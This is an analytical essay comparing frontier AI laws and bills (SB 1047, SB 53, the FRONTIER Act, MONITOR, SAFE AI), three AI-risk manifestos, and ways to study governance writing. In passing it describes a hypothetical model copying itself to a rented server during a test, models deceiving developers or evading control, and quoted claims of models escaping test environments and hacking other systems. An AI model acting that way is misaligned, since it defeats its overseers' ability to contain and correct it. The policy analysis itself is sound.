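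Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed with the bill's author that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected to a rule based on a model's size and cost, which could give the public false confidence because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The EU's 2021 proposal had based its rules on how systems were used.

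A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It kept the 10²⁶ threshold he had criticised but replaced most of the earlier bill's restrictions with disclosure requirements. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

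The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, reuses much of SB 53's wording, so the three texts can be compared almost as versions of one document.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations, plus a cost of over $100 million | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Minimum harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
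| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Developer discloses how it decides | Developer discloses how it decides, and officials can step in during an emergency |
| When developers must report loss of control | When a model's unrequested behaviour raises the risk of critical harm | When it causes death or bodily injury | Whenever it happens |
| Usual reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
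| Status | Vetoed | Law | Not law |

The most interesting change is in the row on loss of control. Suppose a model copies itself to a rented server during a test, and engineers find and delete the copy two days later, before anyone is hurt. If the developer had lost control of the model, it would have to report this under the FRONTIER Act, but not under SB 53's provision on loss of control. SB 53 might still require a report if the model had deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

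These laws set a much lower threshold for "catastrophic" than the research literature does. The Future of Humanity Institute did not count an earthquake that kills 10,000 people as a global catastrophe, while SB 53's threshold is 50 casualties. A local disaster could therefore meet the legal definition. The laws are connected to catastrophic AI risk mainly through the causes they list, which include help with weapons of mass destruction and a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

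SB 53's duty to report on internal use passes the test, because a model that has not been released cannot discriminate against the company's customers. The published frameworks pass only in part, because they extend an old demand for transparency to a new subject.

The law's practical effect depends on enforcement. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, Ziosi (2026) argues that California's choices in implementing it affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

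### Three federal proposals in late 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. None is law.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would divide developers into tiers. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check that it follows the framework. For the largest developers, a licensed "independent verification organisation" would also judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors for the July bill, which is still before House committees.

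A developer that promised to run one weak test, and ran it, would pass the first check but could fail the second. The bill counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If a model offered $30 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $20 billion, so its safeguards would count as adequate. The formula is much harder to apply to human extinction, because people disagree on what number to use for the damage.

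The bill also lets officials raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, some of those models could fall outside the law, and officials would need Congress to extend it to them.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's activities if there were an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan. Three of the bill's four triggers for an incident report require no harm, as the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out.

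Soon after the July text, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the bill after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ten years earlier, the White House's research plan had treated such confinement as a research problem. Targeted News Service reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the original bill, published a summary of a revised version on 19 November.

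Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR bill on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote that he had been hearing about "the existential threat to humankind for years" and that researchers were losing control of AI agents. The essay shows Schiff's motivation, but it is weaker evidence for the second condition than a definition in the bill would be.

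Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI proposal on 19 November and followed it with a discussion draft. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Jacobs justified the proposal by saying that companies' own models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

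Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three, using the revised version of FRONTIER.

| | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main condition for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
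| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on capability growth | No | No | Yes, if the regulator sets them |
| Stage | Revised bill | Newly announced bill | Discussion draft |

The last and most unusual measure in the SAFE AI draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into frontier models, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow the Center to ban fully automated AI research. They call SAFE AI the first bill to address the pace of development and AI that improves itself. They think its biggest problem is that most of its provisions would take 18 months to come into force.

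Worry about a present harm such as unemployment could explain part of this, since it might lead someone to want AI to improve more slowly. But job losses don't explain why people should oversee AI that does AI research, whereas I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion does. A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only have the centre track such research. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development.

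Before these three proposals, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have made testing before release compulsory and put the Department of Energy in charge, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### Which measures pass?

| Measure | Counterpart before 2023 | What changed | Result | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
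| Computing thresholds | Rules sorted by use | Duties depend on the scale of training | Passes | In force in the EU and California; federal version revoked |
| Reports on training or internal use | Registration of high-risk systems | Duties begin before a model has outside users | Passes | In force in California for internal use; federal version revoked |
| Dangerous-capability tests | General testing before deployment | Developers test for help with weapons and evasion of control | Passes for what they test, not for the duty to test | EU law, with details in a voluntary code |
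| Published safety frameworks | Calls for transparency | Developers explain how they manage catastrophic risk | Passes in part | In force in California |
| Incident reports | Reports on serious incidents with high-risk systems | Deception or loss of control can be an incident | Passes in part | In force in California, with a narrower trigger than in FRONTIER |
| Pre-release approval | Conformity assessment of high-risk systems | Government approves the model itself | Doubtful | US bills only |
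| Limits on capability growth | None in the official texts compared here | A regulator could slow development | Passes | US discussion draft only |

Requiring approval before release is doubtful evidence that catastrophic-risk concerns changed what governance documents recommend, because ordinary harms can also justify it. Governments approve medicines one at a time for reasons unrelated to losing human control. An AI licensing rule would be clearer evidence if it required the regulator to refuse a licence to any model that could evade shutdown.

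SB 53 suggests that computing thresholds exist mainly to pick out the most capable models, not to spare small companies the paperwork. The law already uses revenue to decide which developers are large enough for the heaviest duties, so a computing threshold isn't necessary for that purpose.

The table shows how far the content of recommendations has moved in a handful of prominent texts, not how many documents contain them.

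### What three camps ask for

Oldenburg and Papyshev's main subject is a set of three manifestos, each chosen to represent a camp in the debate about AI risk. They examined how each text describes the future, the social order, the role of science and people's ability to change course. The recommendations could hardly be further apart:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2025) expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity. It calls for international action to halt or strictly control development, with a global "off switch".
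- The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) treats growth as the source of everything good and regulation as an obstacle. It recommends faster development and free markets.
- The Distributed AI Research Institute's research philosophy (2022) starts from present injustice. It calls for research that communities help to design, payment for those who take part, and the right to refuse to build harmful systems.

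The first and third both allow people to decide not to build something. But a global off switch would require governments to agree, while a community could refuse a particular surveillance system on its own. The reasons also differ, so a change in how people see the risk can change who is supposed to act as well as what they should do.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also find that each of the three manifestos presents the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt its preferred remedy. They think this narrows the choices open to policymakers. Their reading is reasonable, though a warning that disaster will follow unless people act assumes that they can act.

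One text can't represent a whole camp. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute holds one of the most pessimistic positions among people worried about extinction. Many of the others would settle for tests, audits and incident reports. The Distributed AI Research Institute's text is about how to conduct research and was not meant as a programme for legislation. The comparison probably makes the camps look further apart than a larger sample would.

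It also doesn't show that any manifesto influenced a law. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such narratives are increasingly appearing in policy, but they say they don't know how the ideas reach policymakers and suggest interviews to find out. The measures in force don't closely match any of the three manifestos. California's law neither halts development nor leaves it unregulated, and it gives affected communities no right of refusal.

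### An instrument for comparing proposals

A newer method could handle many more documents. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, describe a tool that scores how strongly an AI policy emphasises five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. They built scoring guides from expert opinion and computer analysis of policy texts, then compared their own model's scores with those of commercial language models. The tool does not assess whether a policy is effective or desirable.

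Researchers could use it to check whether proposals after 2023 put more weight on safety and less on civil rights than earlier ones, which would also be useful evidence on displacement. But with only these five goals, it can't isolate catastrophic risk. A bill on the brakes of self-driving lorries and a bill on models that resist shutdown could both score high on safety and security. FRONTIER might also score high on national security, because it covers weapons and cyberattacks.

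The tool might also give similar scores to proposals that emphasize a risk equally but recommend different things. For example, two bills could devote the same number of pages to loss of control, even though one requires an annual report to Congress and the other lets a regulator stop training. To measure how recommendations changed, researchers would need a separate scoring guide for catastrophic risk and a record of what each proposal requires, from whom, and with what penalty.

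### Do papers that only mention the risk recommend anything different?

A paper that mentions extinction in a single sentence makes no recommendation about it, but the rest of the paper might still differ from one that never mentions it. The author may also be more inclined to call for strict testing, or may have just added the sentence to an otherwise unchanged article. The 2026 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that even a full section on the risk can leave the treatment of policy unchanged, but it is only one text.

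Comparing all the papers that mention extinction risk with all those that don't would be misleading, because the two groups probably cover different subjects. In the invented example below, the share of papers that recommend tests for dangerous capabilities is 60% for papers on frontier models and 10% for papers on other AI, and these shares are the same whether or not the papers mention extinction.

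| Invented sample | Papers with a token mention | Papers with no mention |
|---|---|---|
| On frontier models | 800, of which 480 recommend tests | 200, of which 120 recommend tests |
| On other AI | 200, of which 20 recommend tests | 800, of which 80 recommend tests |
| All papers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

The totals suggest that mentioning extinction goes with a 30-point increase in support for tests. Within each subject the difference is zero.

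A fair comparison would therefore match papers by subject, year and type of journal. One group of readers would grade each paper's treatment of the risk. A second group would record the paper's recommendations from a copy with every mention of the risk removed, so that dramatic language could not affect how strict the recommendations seemed. The second group would use specific categories, such as the measures in the table above, because "more oversight" could refer to many different measures.

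The study would have to be fairly large. If 20% of papers with no mention recommended a measure, researchers would need about 290 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% among papers with a token mention, at the usual significance level. If one AI governance paper in ten contained a token mention, they would have to screen about 2,900 papers to find 290, and more if some had no suitable match.

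Even if papers that mention extinction clearly recommend stricter rules than papers that don't, the cause would be uncertain, since worried authors may both mention extinction and prefer stricter rules. Comparing preprints with their published versions would help, because some authors add a sentence on existential risk between the two. Researchers could check whether the recommendations changed at the same time, and compare those papers with others that were revised without adding such a sentence.
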